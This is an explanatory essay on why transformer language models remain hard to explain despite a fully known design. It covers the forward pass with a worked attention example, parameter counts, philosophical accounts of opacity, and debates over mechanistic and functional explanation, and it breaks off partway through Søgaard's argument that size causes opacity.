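# Why language models with a fully known design remain hard to explain, and whether the problem is philosophical or empirical

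## What is known by design in a transformer and what is not

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations. People choose the operations and their order, which together make up the architecture. An automatic process called training, not a person, sets the weights, which are the numbers the operations use.

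Engineers can state every operation in a transformer exactly, but nobody can say in general how a trained one arrives at its answers. Philosophers and computer scientists accept the same description of the machinery but disagree about what kind of problem this is. Some think it is ordinary scientific ignorance, which experiments will reduce in time. Others think that trained models are too large for a person to grasp, or that researchers have never settled what would count as an explanation of a model. A few think that the known design leaves nothing deep to explain.

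### The written program is short

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) sets out a whole GPT-style transformer, including its training and use, in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode (a program meant for people to read). *microgpt* (Karpathy, February 2026) provides a working version in 200 lines of plain Python, which trains a tiny transformer on 32,000 names in about a minute on a laptop and then generates new ones. "Everything else is just efficiency," Karpathy writes. A chat system takes more code, but not vastly more. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) puts Karpathy's small ChatGPT-style system at around 8,000 lines, including its web page. Commercial models differ from the 200-line version in many details, such as how they encode word order, but Karpathy says that none of these changes the core algorithm.

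The people who build these models still don't understand much of what goes on inside them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". It calls the distance between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and suggests that this gap may widen as models grow. *Making sense of transformer success* (Angius, Perconti and colleagues, 2025) starts from the contrast between a transformer's relatively simple components and its near-human command of language. It quotes the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who sees "no ultimate theoretical reason why anything like this should work". Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) had already described the transformer as a blueprint in the form of a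 list of equations, and noted how little anyone knew beyond that outline.

### One forward pass, step by step

The forward pass is the calculation that turns a text into probabilities for its next piece. The version below follows Phuong and Hutter's account of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, but leaves out the small constant terms (biases) that GPT-2 adds.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments such as "ing" and "pre". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. For the token with number $w_t$ at position $t$, the program looks up one column of weights for the token and another for the position, and adds them:

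$$x_t = W_e[:, w_t] + W_p[:, t]$$

In GPT-2 small, the smallest version, the resulting vector (a list of numbers) has 768 entries. The position term keeps the program from treating a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

From here on, every position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Before either block reads the vector, the program rescales it to a standard size, giving $\hat{x}_t$.

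Attention is the only place where information moves from one position to another. Inside one attention head, three matrices of weights turn each vector into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t = W_q \hat{x}_t, \qquad k_s = W_k \hat{x}_s, \qquad v_s = W_v \hat{x}_s$$

The head multiplies the query at the current position $t$ with the key at each position $s$ up to and including $t$, entry by entry, and sums the products. A large sum means a good match. It then divides by the square root of the key's length $d$ and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

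$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s$$

The output $o_t$ is a blend of the values, with the best-matching positions contributing most. Millière (2025), in *Transformers*, an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, warns that the word "attention" is misleading because the design did not come from psychology. Angius and colleagues make a similar point about "query" and "key", which are terms left over from information retrieval.

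An example small enough to do by hand helps. Take the three tokens "the cat sat", let the stream hold two numbers per position, and skip the rescaling. The question is what the head adds at the third position. Suppose training has left these weights:

$$W_q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_v = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

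With $x_3 = (1,1)$, the query at the third position is $(2,-1)$. Each key equals its vector, and each value is that vector with its two entries swapped.

| Token | Vector and key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.62 | (0, 1) |
| cat | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.71 | 0.49 | 0.07 | (1, 0) |
| sat | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.31 | (1, 1) |

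The exponentials sum to 6.63, and dividing each by that sum gives the attention weights. The largest weight, 0.62, is on "the", so this head's output at this position comes mostly from that token. The output is 0.62 × (0, 1) + 0.07 × (1, 0) + 0.31 × (1, 1) = (0.38, 0.93). Adding this to the stream changes (1, 1) to (1.38, 1.93).

If the signs of the two non-zero entries in $W_q$ are flipped and everything else stays the same, the query becomes (−2, 1), the attention weights become 0.09, 0.73 and 0.18, and the output becomes (0.91, 0.27). The head now draws mostly on "cat". The formulas are the same in both runs, so knowing them is not enough to predict which word will matter most. Knowing the weight matrices as well is enough to predict that, but not to tell what the first entry of the vector stands for, if anything.

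GPT-2 small runs twelve such heads side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices and with queries, keys and values 64 numbers long. The program joins their outputs end to end, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the stream:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + W_o\,[o_t^1; o_t^2; \dots; o_t^{12}]$$

The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. One matrix stretches the vector to four times its length, a fixed curve named GELU pushes negative entries towards zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged, and a second matrix shrinks the vector back:

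$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 \hat{x}_t)$$

After the last layer, a final matrix $W_u$ gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_u \hat{x}_t)$. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again, so a chatbot's answer is produced one token at a time.

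Angius and colleagues describe two of these steps loosely. In Phuong and Hutter's formulas, every head reads each token's whole vector through its own matrices, and training decides what the resulting queries, keys and values contain. Angius and colleagues say instead that the model divides the vector into portions, one per head, and that categories such as verb tense always occupy the same portion. If that were right, people would know by design where to find a verb's tense, and the model would be much easier to explain. The idea may have come from program code, which often computes the queries, keys and values of all heads together and then slices those results, as Karpathy's does, rather than slicing the token's vector.

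Calling a language model an autoencoder is also loose, because an autoencoder has to reproduce its own input, while a GPT-style model has to predict a token it cannot yet see. The condition $s \le t$ in the attention formula hides that token.

### 124 million numbers that no one chose

The formulas also fix the number of weights. In each layer, the query, key, value and output matrices, taken over all heads, are each $d \times d$, where $d$ is now the width of the stream. The two feed-forward matrices hold $4d^2$ weights each, so a layer has $12d^2$ in total. Karpathy's toy model has one layer of width 16, which gives 12 × 16² = 3,072 weights. Its token, position and output tables add 1,120, for the total of 4,192 that his program prints when it starts.

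GPT-2 small has 12 layers of width 768. Each layer holds about 12 × 768² weights, which makes about 85 million across all 12. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and the model accepts texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so the two embedding tables add (50,257 + 1,024) × 768 weights, or about 39 million. The output matrix adds none because GPT-2 reuses the token table for it. The total is roughly 124 million. People chose the number of layers, the width and the maximum text length, but none of the 124 million weights. GPT-2 small is also very small by current standards. Karpathy gives hundreds of billions of weights for models of the GPT-4 class.

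Training starts from small random weights. The program runs the forward pass on a text from the training collection and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities,

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. A perfect prediction costs nothing, and a confident mistake costs a lot. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small nudge would lower the loss, and the program nudges all of them at once: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, with $\eta$ a small step size. Then it takes the next text. In Karpathy's toy the average loss per token starts near 3.3, which is what blind guessing among 27 symbols costs, and falls to about 2.37 after a thousand steps. In other words,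 the typical probability of the right letter rises from under 4 per cent to about 9. Along the way the weights come to reflect facts such as that "q" and "u" go together. No line of the program mentions "q" or "u". Swap the file of names for a file of city names, Karpathy notes, and the same code produces a generator of city names.

This first stage produces a model that continues documents. Post-training turns it into a chatbot, in a process Karpathy describes as two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same training on hand-picked conversations instead of documents. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, people, another model or an ordinary program score them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers have a good deal of say at this stage in the behaviour they train for, but they do not write the weight changes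 that produce it or add a separate component for, say, politeness. Post-training changes the values of the existing weights and leaves the architecture the same.

We can distinguish the written program, which is the code people wrote for the architecture and the training procedure, from the learned procedure, which is whatever method the trained weights carry out when the model solves a task. Knowing the written program rules out very little about the learned procedure, and that is partly on purpose. Millière points out that transformers have weak "inductive biases", meaning that their design makes few assumptions about the material. An older recurrent network had to read a text in order and compress everything it had read into a single memory. A convolutional network assumes that what matters in an image lies close together. A transformer can relate any item to any earlier one on the basis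 of content, which is one of the reasons people give for its success with language, images and robot control.

### Which kinds of transparency a transformer has

The popular term "black box" is too blunt for a language model, because anyone with the file can print out every number in it. Philosophers of science have more precise terms, and most discussions begin with a 2009 definition by Paul Humphreys, which Greif quotes in full in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge about it. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if, given the person's nature, they could not know them all. Opacity in this sense depends on who the person is and on which elements count as relevant, and Greif notes that in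 many cases there is no common standard for relevance.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training in reading code to focus on the opacity that troubles experts with full access. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge they might have. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system as a whole carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine and with particular data. She draws on the same concepts of classical computation that the vision scientist David Marr used to develop his levels for information processors, and functional and run transparency each resemble one of those levels. An expert can have one kind of transparency without another. Cosmologists understood the mathematics behind two standard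 software packages for the same kind of calculation, but coding errors came to light only when a survey team compared the outputs. And when cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, experts can't find the fault by examining the algorithm or the code.

How transparent a transformer is on this scheme depends on which of two algorithms one means. In a footnote on machine learning, Creel distinguishes the algorithm that guides the learning from the one that results from it. The first is about as transparent as software gets. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that beginners in machine learning often have to write the central part of the training procedure as an exercise. But the algorithm that results from training lacks functional transparency. Creel grants that an expert could follow a new input through a neural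 network, neuron by neuron, to the output. The expert would still not know why the network got the answer right or how much each neuron contributed.

It is less clear whether a transformer has structural transparency. Duede and Davey conclude that a trained network lacks it because it lacks functional transparency. Creel would resist that as a general rule, because she holds that each kind of transparency can occur without the others. She also allows that, in a sense, people know how the code realises the algorithm in smaller networks. But her definition is stricter than that concession and requires understanding how the code brings about the result, not just being able to read the code. In a transformer, the code does this through weights whose individual contributions nobody knows. On that reading, the written program has structural transparency, but the trained model has at most a limited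 form of it.

Transformers do best on run transparency. Someone who has the weights can record every intermediate number in a forward pass, for any input, as often as they like. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable for a brain. But a person can have the complete record without knowing what it means, and the record is very long. Processing one token in GPT-2 small takes more than 120 million multiplications, so a person doing one per second, day and night, would need almost four years. Humphreys suggested that slowing a process down until a human could examine each step would make it transparent. Creel replies that this is possible only in principle for a long enough program, and that following one path from input to output would not show how the system treats other inputs anyway.

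A very long computation can still be understood, as Duede and Davey illustrate with the four colour theorem. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem with a program that checked 1,834 graphs over more than a month of computing. No mathematician can survey the whole proof, but at any moment Appel and Haken could have said what the machine was doing, such as trying to colour graph number 734 much as they would have done themselves. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that sorts graphs into colourable and not colourable and has never made a mistake. An observer might be able to tell which graph the network is working on, but nobody could say how it is judging the graph. A transformer that answers questions about grammar or chess is opaque in the same way.

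A model is inference-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say, on inspection, how its training data produced its weights. Transformers of any practical size are both. They are training-opaque because each update to the weights depends on their current values, so training on the same texts in a different order produces different weights. Philosophers disagree about which properties of a network make it inference-opaque, though size is the obvious candidate.

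Both definitions contain the words "on inspection". People can learn little by looking at a table of 124 million numbers, but a researcher can also change some of the numbers and see what happens, which is how people study most things they did not build. Calling a transformer inference-opaque therefore describes how well people understand it today, and experiments could still improve that understanding.

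### When the gap would count as philosophical

The lack of an explanation does not by itself make a problem philosophical. In 1911 physicists discovered that some metals lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. By 1926 they had the equations that govern electrons in a metal, which were something like a full specification, but it took them until 1957 to explain the effect from those equations, through ordinary theory and experiment.

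The gap in explaining transformers is empirical if more experiments, judged by standards researchers already agree on, would close it, even if those experiments would be expensive, difficult, or take a century. The gap is philosophical if researchers dispute the standards themselves, or if no finding could close it.

Suppose that a model correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. A team traces this to a few attention heads that carry the information that "keys" is plural to the last position. When the team switches those heads off, the model writes "is", and the team can also predict which other sentences the model will get wrong. If everyone in the field accepts this as an explanation, the remaining work is to do the same for thousands of other abilities. But a critic may object that the team has only redescribed the arithmetic, and that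 an explanation would have to include why training produced these heads, or what they have to do with grammar. A colleague may reply that reliable prediction is all anyone should want. More measurements on sentences about keys will not settle that argument, because the two disagree about what the measurements have to achieve.

The gap would also be philosophical if no finding could close it. Greif distinguishes writers who see opacity as a technical problem that better methods can solve from those who see it as essential. The second view does not by itself establish such a gap, because Humphreys's essential opacity depends on the nature of the person trying to know, and Greif reads it as a claim about the realistic limits of actual people, not about what is logically possible. Psychologists measure how much a person can hold in mind, so if no unaided human can take in a large model's learned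 procedure, that will be an empirical discovery about humans. The dispute would then be over whether someone who has to rely on instruments or another AI system to predict and correct the model can be said to understand it, which is again a dispute about standards.

The answer may also differ from one question about a model to another. We can find out which earlier word a head drew on by reading off some numbers, as in the example with the cat, but whether the model knows any grammar may be a different kind of question.

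## The view that the gap is empirical and cognitive science can close it

Angius and colleagues think that language models should be studied the way psychologists and neuroscientists study the human brain. Nobody designed the brain or can tell from its cells how a person understands a sentence, but scientists can still study it. Angius and colleagues describe their work as epistemology and do not use the word "empirical" for the gap itself, but their paper is a detailed case for treating it as empirical. If they are right, the learned procedure inside a transformer is one more unknown that scientists can investigate with methods they already have.

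### From "can machines think?" to "how can they?"

In 1950 Alan Turing asked whether machines can think, and proposed a test that a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell it from a person in ordinary conversation. Angius and colleagues think language models have more or less passed this test and that Turing's question is no longer the central one. They point out that most arguments against meaning in computers date from the 1980s and 1990s, while millions of people now talk to chatbots. They ask why the models work so well in ordinary cases, whereas engineers who work on "explainable AI" usually ask why a system made a particular mistake.

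A reviewer of their paper objected that nobody is entitled to ask how machines think before establishing that they can. The paper calls this the "can comes first" objection and answers it by separating two kinds of possibility. The first is a priori, a matter of what a thing essentially is, and philosophers explore it by imagining cases. David Chalmers, for example, imagined "zombies" that are physically identical to people but feel nothing, and argued that if such beings are possible, then physical processes cannot fully explain the mind. The second is a posteriori, and we only have to look at what has happened to establish it. If something has happened, it was possible, and we can go on to ask how.

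The paper compares machine thinking to powered flight. Since people have built machines that fly, we can ask what made this possible. The answer includes imitating animals, learning more physics and finding out which quantities matter. The word "flight" now covers jets and hang gliders as well as birds and bats, because the same laws apply to all of them. Angius and colleagues expect "thinking" to widen in the same way. They ask anyone who finds the evidence for machine thinking too weak to grant the point "for the sake of argument".

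Human thought also comes from a system that nobody designed and that is hard to see into, and cognitive scientists have three established ways of explaining it: functional analysis, mechanistic explanation and simulation. Researchers already use all three on language models. On this view, the models therefore do not need a new kind of explanation, although a great deal of work of a familiar kind remains.

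### Explaining an ability by simpler abilities

Functional analysis explains what a system can do by breaking the ability into simpler ones. Angius and colleagues start from the philosopher Ernest Nagel's 1961 account, which they read as behavioural, meaning that to have a function is to behave in a certain way. By that standard, a model that solves puzzles about other people's mistaken beliefs has whatever psychological function the puzzles test. This is easy to check but explains very little, because the function is only another name for the behaviour.

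Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, quotes a more ambitious formula from Nagel. On this formula, the function of chlorophyll is to enable plants to photosynthesise, in the sense that they could not do so without it, so plants that photosynthesise must contain chlorophyll. Cummins objects that a system can often work without a part that has a function in it. Artificial pumps can replace hearts, and a left kidney has a function even though the right one could do the job alone. Even a valid deduction would not explain why the part is there, just as we can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow without explaining why the building is that tall.

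That objection matters for transformers. Suppose someone discovers that an attention head carries information about plural nouns. Nobody assigned it that function, so identifying the function does not explain how the head acquired it. A functional analysis may therefore reduce inference-opacity without reducing training-opacity.

Functions do explain the behaviour of the larger system, Cummins argues. He contrasts two ways of explaining an ability. One appeals to a general law, as when we explain why a cork rises in water by Archimedes' principle, which applies to every submerged object. The other breaks the ability down into simpler ones, as when we explain how an assembly line can make a product by listing the simpler tasks that each worker or machine can do and the order in which they do them. Cummins defines functions in terms of the second kind of explanation. A part $x$ functions as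 a $\phi$ in a system $s$, relative to an analysis of how $s$ is able to $\psi$, if $x$ can $\phi$ in $s$ and the analysis explains the system's ability to $\psi$ partly by appealing to $x$'s ability to $\phi$.

The circulatory system is the usual example. In an account of how the system moves food, oxygen and waste around the body, the heart functions as a pump because it can pump and the account depends on its doing so. The heart also makes a noise, but the account does not depend on that. Physiologists can then analyse the heart into atria, ventricles and valves, and continue until they reach parts so simple that general laws cover them.

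Cummins considers an analysis more interesting the simpler the component abilities are than the ability it explains, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more complex their organisation is. Computer science can explain how a machine that merely stores ones and zeros solves logic problems, and this explanation does well on all three criteria. In such cases, the explanation depends mostly on how the components are organised and little on what they are made of. Cummins therefore finds it plausible that a person and a machine could solve a problem for substantially the same reason. This is good support for using his method on language models.

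Angius and colleagues apply the method by dividing linguistic ability into abilities such as theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people believe. They then divide theory of mind into solving several false-belief tasks, and divide solving one of those tasks into correctly answering 16 prompts that cover eight scenarios. By Cummins's standards this is a weak analysis. Working out what someone believes is hardly simpler than holding a conversation, and the 16 correct answers are a sample of the ability rather than simpler abilities that produce it. Cummins gives a similar example of a bad analysis, which explains the noise of the circulatory system by the noises of its parts.

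The paper also acknowledges a bigger shortfall, which is that researchers can hardly match sub-functions to components in language models. Citing a 1983 book by Cummins, it says that an analysis becomes an explanation only when each sub-function has a component that performs it. Cummins was less strict in 1975, when he allowed that the steps of a recipe can explain how a novice bakes a cake, although no separate part of the cook is responsible for stirring. Perhaps a list of steps could explain a language model too, but researchers would still have to show that the model follows those steps and not others that lead to the same answer, and the obvious way to do that is to examine its internal workings.

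### Filling in the sketch

A mechanistic explanation describes what is inside a system. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their main example is neurotransmission, by which one nerve cell signals to the next. An electrical change reaches the end of the first cell, which releases neurotransmitter molecules. These drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical state.

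Each step has its own mechanism. The electrical change, for instance, involves channels in the cell's membrane. A rise in voltage repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped piece of the channel. The piece rotates and opens a pore, and sodium ions flow in. Biologists usually stop explaining at molecules and ions, without going on to quantum physics. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out" and note that different fields stop in different places.

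Scientists intervene on a system to find out which parts matter. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation on this idea, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies it to neural networks. In Woodward's theory, one variable is a direct cause of another if some possible change to the first would alter the second, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. Neuroscientists intervene with drugs, with light or by removing genes. In a language model, a researcher can simply overwrite some numbers during a forward pass.

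Knowing a model's design does not replace empirical work. Millière and Buckner call it the "Re-description Fallacy" to decide what a model can do by saying that it only predicts words or multiplies matrices. Detecting information inside a model is not enough either. If somebody throws block letters into a pond, a sensitive instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not use the word for anything. Researchers therefore also have to test whether the model uses the information they detect.

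Machamer and colleagues define a mechanism sketch as a description with gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill. In *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue that every functional analysis is a mechanism sketch. When a psychologist draws a box labelled "short-term memory", the box is a placeholder for whatever in the brain does the remembering. Once neuroscientists fill in the missing structure, the functional analysis becomes a full mechanistic explanation. In his blog post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concludes that psychology and neuroscience describe the same mechanisms and that psychology has no separate kind of explanation.

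Verb agreement, as in the invented example with the cabinet, shows how this might work in a transformer. Suppose the text begins "The dogs by the gate". A functional analysis might divide the choice of "are" into three jobs: find the subject, register that it is plural, and favour the verb form that agrees. This sketch would fit a person or a hand-written grammar program equally well, so the team then looks for the parts of the model that do these jobs. It finds an attention head whose query at the last position matches the key for "dogs" much better than the key for "gate", so "dogs" gets most of the attention weight. The value that the head copies from "dogs" differs between singular and plural nouns, and adding the plural version to the residual stream raises the score for "are". To check this, the team swaps in the value from a sentence about one dog, leaves the rest of the head's calculation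 unchanged, and sees whether the model now writes "is".

Neuroscientists who start from a psychologist's sketch of a mental process still have to discover many of the parts. Researchers studying a transformer start from the opposite end, because they already know all the smallest parts and have to find out which groups of them do which job. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) make much the same point in *Understanding Large Language Models* using Marr's levels, which separate the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Engineers seem to know all three for a language model, but they cannot predict its abilities from them.

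In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) lays out a procedure for this search. Researchers decompose the system into candidate parts and functions, match the functions to the parts, and then, optionally, build a working model from their findings. Work on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, illustrates the procedure. In 2021 Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI sorted the neurons in its first five layers into families and traced how simple edge filters feed line detectors, which feed neurons that detect curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this account, and its artificial curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones. This result supports the account better than a plausible diagram would, because an account that left out something essential would probably have produced a network that was bad at detecting curves.

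Rabiza cites Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook for the broader view that AI systems are now complex enough for researchers to study them the way they study organisms, through their functional organisation. Strict mechanists might object that a neural network is a mathematical object rather than a physical mechanism. Rabiza replies that a mathematical description of a network is a mechanism sketch because it leaves out the hardware, which people seldom need in order to understand the algorithm.

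In simulation, the third method, researchers normally build a hypothesis into a machine. In work published in 1972, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had people think aloud while they solved logic exercises or chose chess moves. They wrote a program that followed the same steps, gave new problems to both the people and the program, and compared the program's record with what the people said. A match supported the hypothesis that people solve such problems in that way. Nobody built a hypothesis about the brain into the transformer, so Angius and colleagues propose "co-simulation", in which researchers use the model to predict the brain and use the brain to form hypotheses about the model.

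### What "thinking" has to name

The reply to the "can comes first" objection depends on how we describe what has happened. Hardly anyone denies that language models write fluent and relevant answers, so a machine can certainly do that. But we can't use those answers to establish that a machine can think, because the objector disputes that writing them involved thinking. The first aeroplanes raised no such difficulty, because anyone watching could see that they stayed in the air.

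*Making sense of transformer success* uses both descriptions. In one place it asks how a transformer produces linguistically adequate outputs, and in another how machines can think. The body of the paper treats it as empirically established that machines have passed Turing's test, but the conclusion lists this as an assumption, along with the claim that meaning in machines is not an illusion. The argument works if the thing to explain is the performance, and the "can" question then no longer arises, but if the thing to explain is thinking, the argument depends on what the objector wanted to see established.

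How researchers describe a model's ability affects what they look for. A team that sets out to explain how a model understands people's beliefs will look for a part of the network that represents those beliefs. If the team sets out to explain how the model answers questions about beliefs correctly, it also has to consider that the model may be matching the wording of familiar stories. Millière and Buckner warn that a psychological test designed for people relies on assumptions about how people pass it, which may be false of a model.

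Angius and colleagues could reply that scientists rarely begin with a settled description of what they are explaining. Machamer and colleagues note that researchers sometimes reconceive the phenomenon, or abandon it, as they learn more about the mechanism. So a team could start from the performance, work out what produces it, and decide later whether to call it "thinking". This seems the right way to proceed, and little of the practical programme depends on the stronger claim. But it postpones Turing's question instead of replacing it, because two people could agree on every detail of the mechanism and still disagree about whether it is thinking.

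Flight is also a misleading model for this kind of explanation. Birds and jets stay up because the same laws of physics apply to both, whatever is inside them. In Cummins's terms, flight is therefore more like the cork than the assembly line, and nobody knows of comparable laws of thinking. When an ability depends on organisation, two systems can both have it but work differently inside. For example, one child may answer 7 × 8 by adding up eights, while another remembers the answer from the times table. Angius and colleagues concede in their conclusion that language models do not seem to need the functional architectures familiar from cognitive science, at least not in their usual form. The methods of cognitive science might therefore apply to language models even if very few of its findings do.

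### Whether the borrowed methods will succeed

Angius and colleagues show that researchers explain language models in the same ways as they explain human minds. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that models require a wholly new kind of explanation, but it does not guarantee that the methods will work on models. The methods' record on language is poor, because by the paper's own account the way a brain understands and produces language "remains essentially a mystery". The textbook successes concern things like blood and nerve cells. Machamer and colleagues made their claims only for molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open whether the same analysis applies to cognition.

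Language models are much easier to experiment on than brains, which is a strong reason to expect faster progress with them. Even so, Angius and colleagues conclude from their survey that the studies available by April 2025 offered only a "scattered and modest picture" of possible mechanisms. Many papers on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, claim to identify a mechanism but instead show a mathematical equivalence, such as a proof that the model's behaviour amounts to a form of regression under certain conditions. The survey's main positive example is the induction head, a small circuit that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Writing in July 2026, Keller and Eisenmann cite further successes, including circuits for reasoning in several steps, but they still consider the field far from its goal of explaining everything that language models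 do.

A sketch can also be wrong, in which case adding detail will not correct it. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA molecules contain holes of different shapes, and that amino acids fall into the matching holes and so line up in the right order to form a protein. The proposal was intelligible and fitted the evidence at the time. Biochemists then found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, hardly varies between species whose DNA is very different, so it was unlikely to contain enough different holes for all their proteins. Machamer and colleagues use the case to show that an explanation can make a phenomenon intelligible and still be incorrect. The same could prove true of the claim that a language model has a theory of mind.

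An error of that sort would not count against the empirical view, because biologists agreed on what would be evidence against the holes, looked for it, and found it. It is less clear that people who study language models agree on what would be evidence against their explanations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for mechanisms inside trained networks, is guided by a belief that networks have a mechanistic description humans can understand, but that the field does not yet share a formal definition of such a description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field should work with philosophers to clarify its concepts and refine its methods.

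Cognitive science cannot simply supply the missing standard, because philosophers disagree about it there too. Weiskopf, in *The Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models*, challenges the claim that psychological models fit smoothly into mechanistic explanations. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* traces the dispute to the nature of tasks. If what makes something a task does not depend on the mechanism that performs it, functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation rather than an unfinished mechanistic one. Suppose a team has correctly worked out the steps by which a model chooses "are" but has not found the attention heads responsible. Piccinini and Craver would call this a mechanism sketch, but for their critics it may already be a complete explanation of one kind. This is a dispute about standards, so if language models and minds have the same explanatory gap, part of that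 gap is philosophical.

Rabiza, who favours the mechanistic approach, worries more about scale. The curve study explained a family of ten neurons in the fifth layer of a network with 22 layers and more than five million weights. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion weights. Large networks may also resemble non-decomposable systems, in which each part's behaviour depends so heavily on the others that assigning any part its own function makes little sense. Physiologists could work out the heart's function partly because it pumps in much the same way whether its owner is digesting or running. If the components of a large language model are not stable in this way, researchers may be able to explain small pieces of the model but never combine those explanations into an account of the whole. Rabiza suggests that they would then do better to study the overall pattern of connections.

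## The view that trained models are too large for people to grasp

Perhaps, as Rabiza's worry about scale suggests, a trained transformer is hard to explain only because it is so large. If so, anyone who could hold all 124 million of GPT-2 small's numbers in mind would easily understand it. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, defends a version of this view. He argues that size alone is enough to stop people seeing why a network answers as it does, and that several other properties people blame are not enough.

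### Adding one property to a model that people understand

Søgaard examines five properties of neural networks. The networks are large. They are continuous, meaning they work with smoothly varying quantities rather than yes-or-no symbols. They are nonlinear, so their outputs are not just weighted sums of their inputs. They are "instrumental", meaning nobody has given their internal numbers a meaning. And they learn incrementally, from small batches of examples in a particular order.

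Søgaard tests whether a property causes opacity by adding it to a small model that everyone finds transparent. If the result is opaque, that property is sufficient for opacity. He adds properties rather than removing them one at a time from a network because the removal test would fail if opacity had more than one source. Similarly, shortening a book's long sentences will not make it easy to read if its topic is also hard.

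He starts with two kinds of model. A decision tree is a set of nested questions. One tree might test colour and then shape, and output "1" for red cylinders and blue boxes and "0" for blue cylinders and red boxes. A naive Bayes classifier records how often each feature occurs with each output and multiplies these frequencies, as if the features were independent. A spam filter of this kind might record how often "prize" occurs in spam and in ordinary mail.

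Either model becomes opaque when it is very large. Nobody can follow a tree with a million nested questions. The problem is less obvious for naive Bayes, because we could read its entries one at a time, but Søgaard illustrates it with film reviews. If a 50-word review contains four positive words and two negative ones, we can say that the four outweigh the two. At the same rate, a 5,000-word review would contain 400 positive and 200 negative words, and no reader could keep them all in mind. Some problems have no solution that relies on only a few features.

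Size also makes networks hard to compare. If we swap two units in a layer, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, the network computes exactly what it did before. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so that many tables of weights can describe the same function. A feed-forward block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 units, and the number of possible orders has more than 9,000 digits. This rules out comparing two networks by eye, but it is weaker evidence that either of them is hard to understand, because reordering the units doesn't make the computation more complicated.

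Continuity fails the test because naive Bayes models are also continuous. Instrumentality fails too. Physicists, for example, multiply volume by density to get mass, then use mass to calculate momentum, and a small decision tree that used mass would still be easy to read. Søgaard thinks a hidden unit in a small network is no harder to understand.

Nonlinearity takes a little more work. The GELU curve in GPT-2 is a smoothed version of a simpler function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Søgaard compares such functions to a tax that starts at a threshold, and strings two steps together:

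$$f(x)=\begin{cases}3x+4 & \text{if } x>30\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}4f(x)+3 & \text{if } f(x)>15\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

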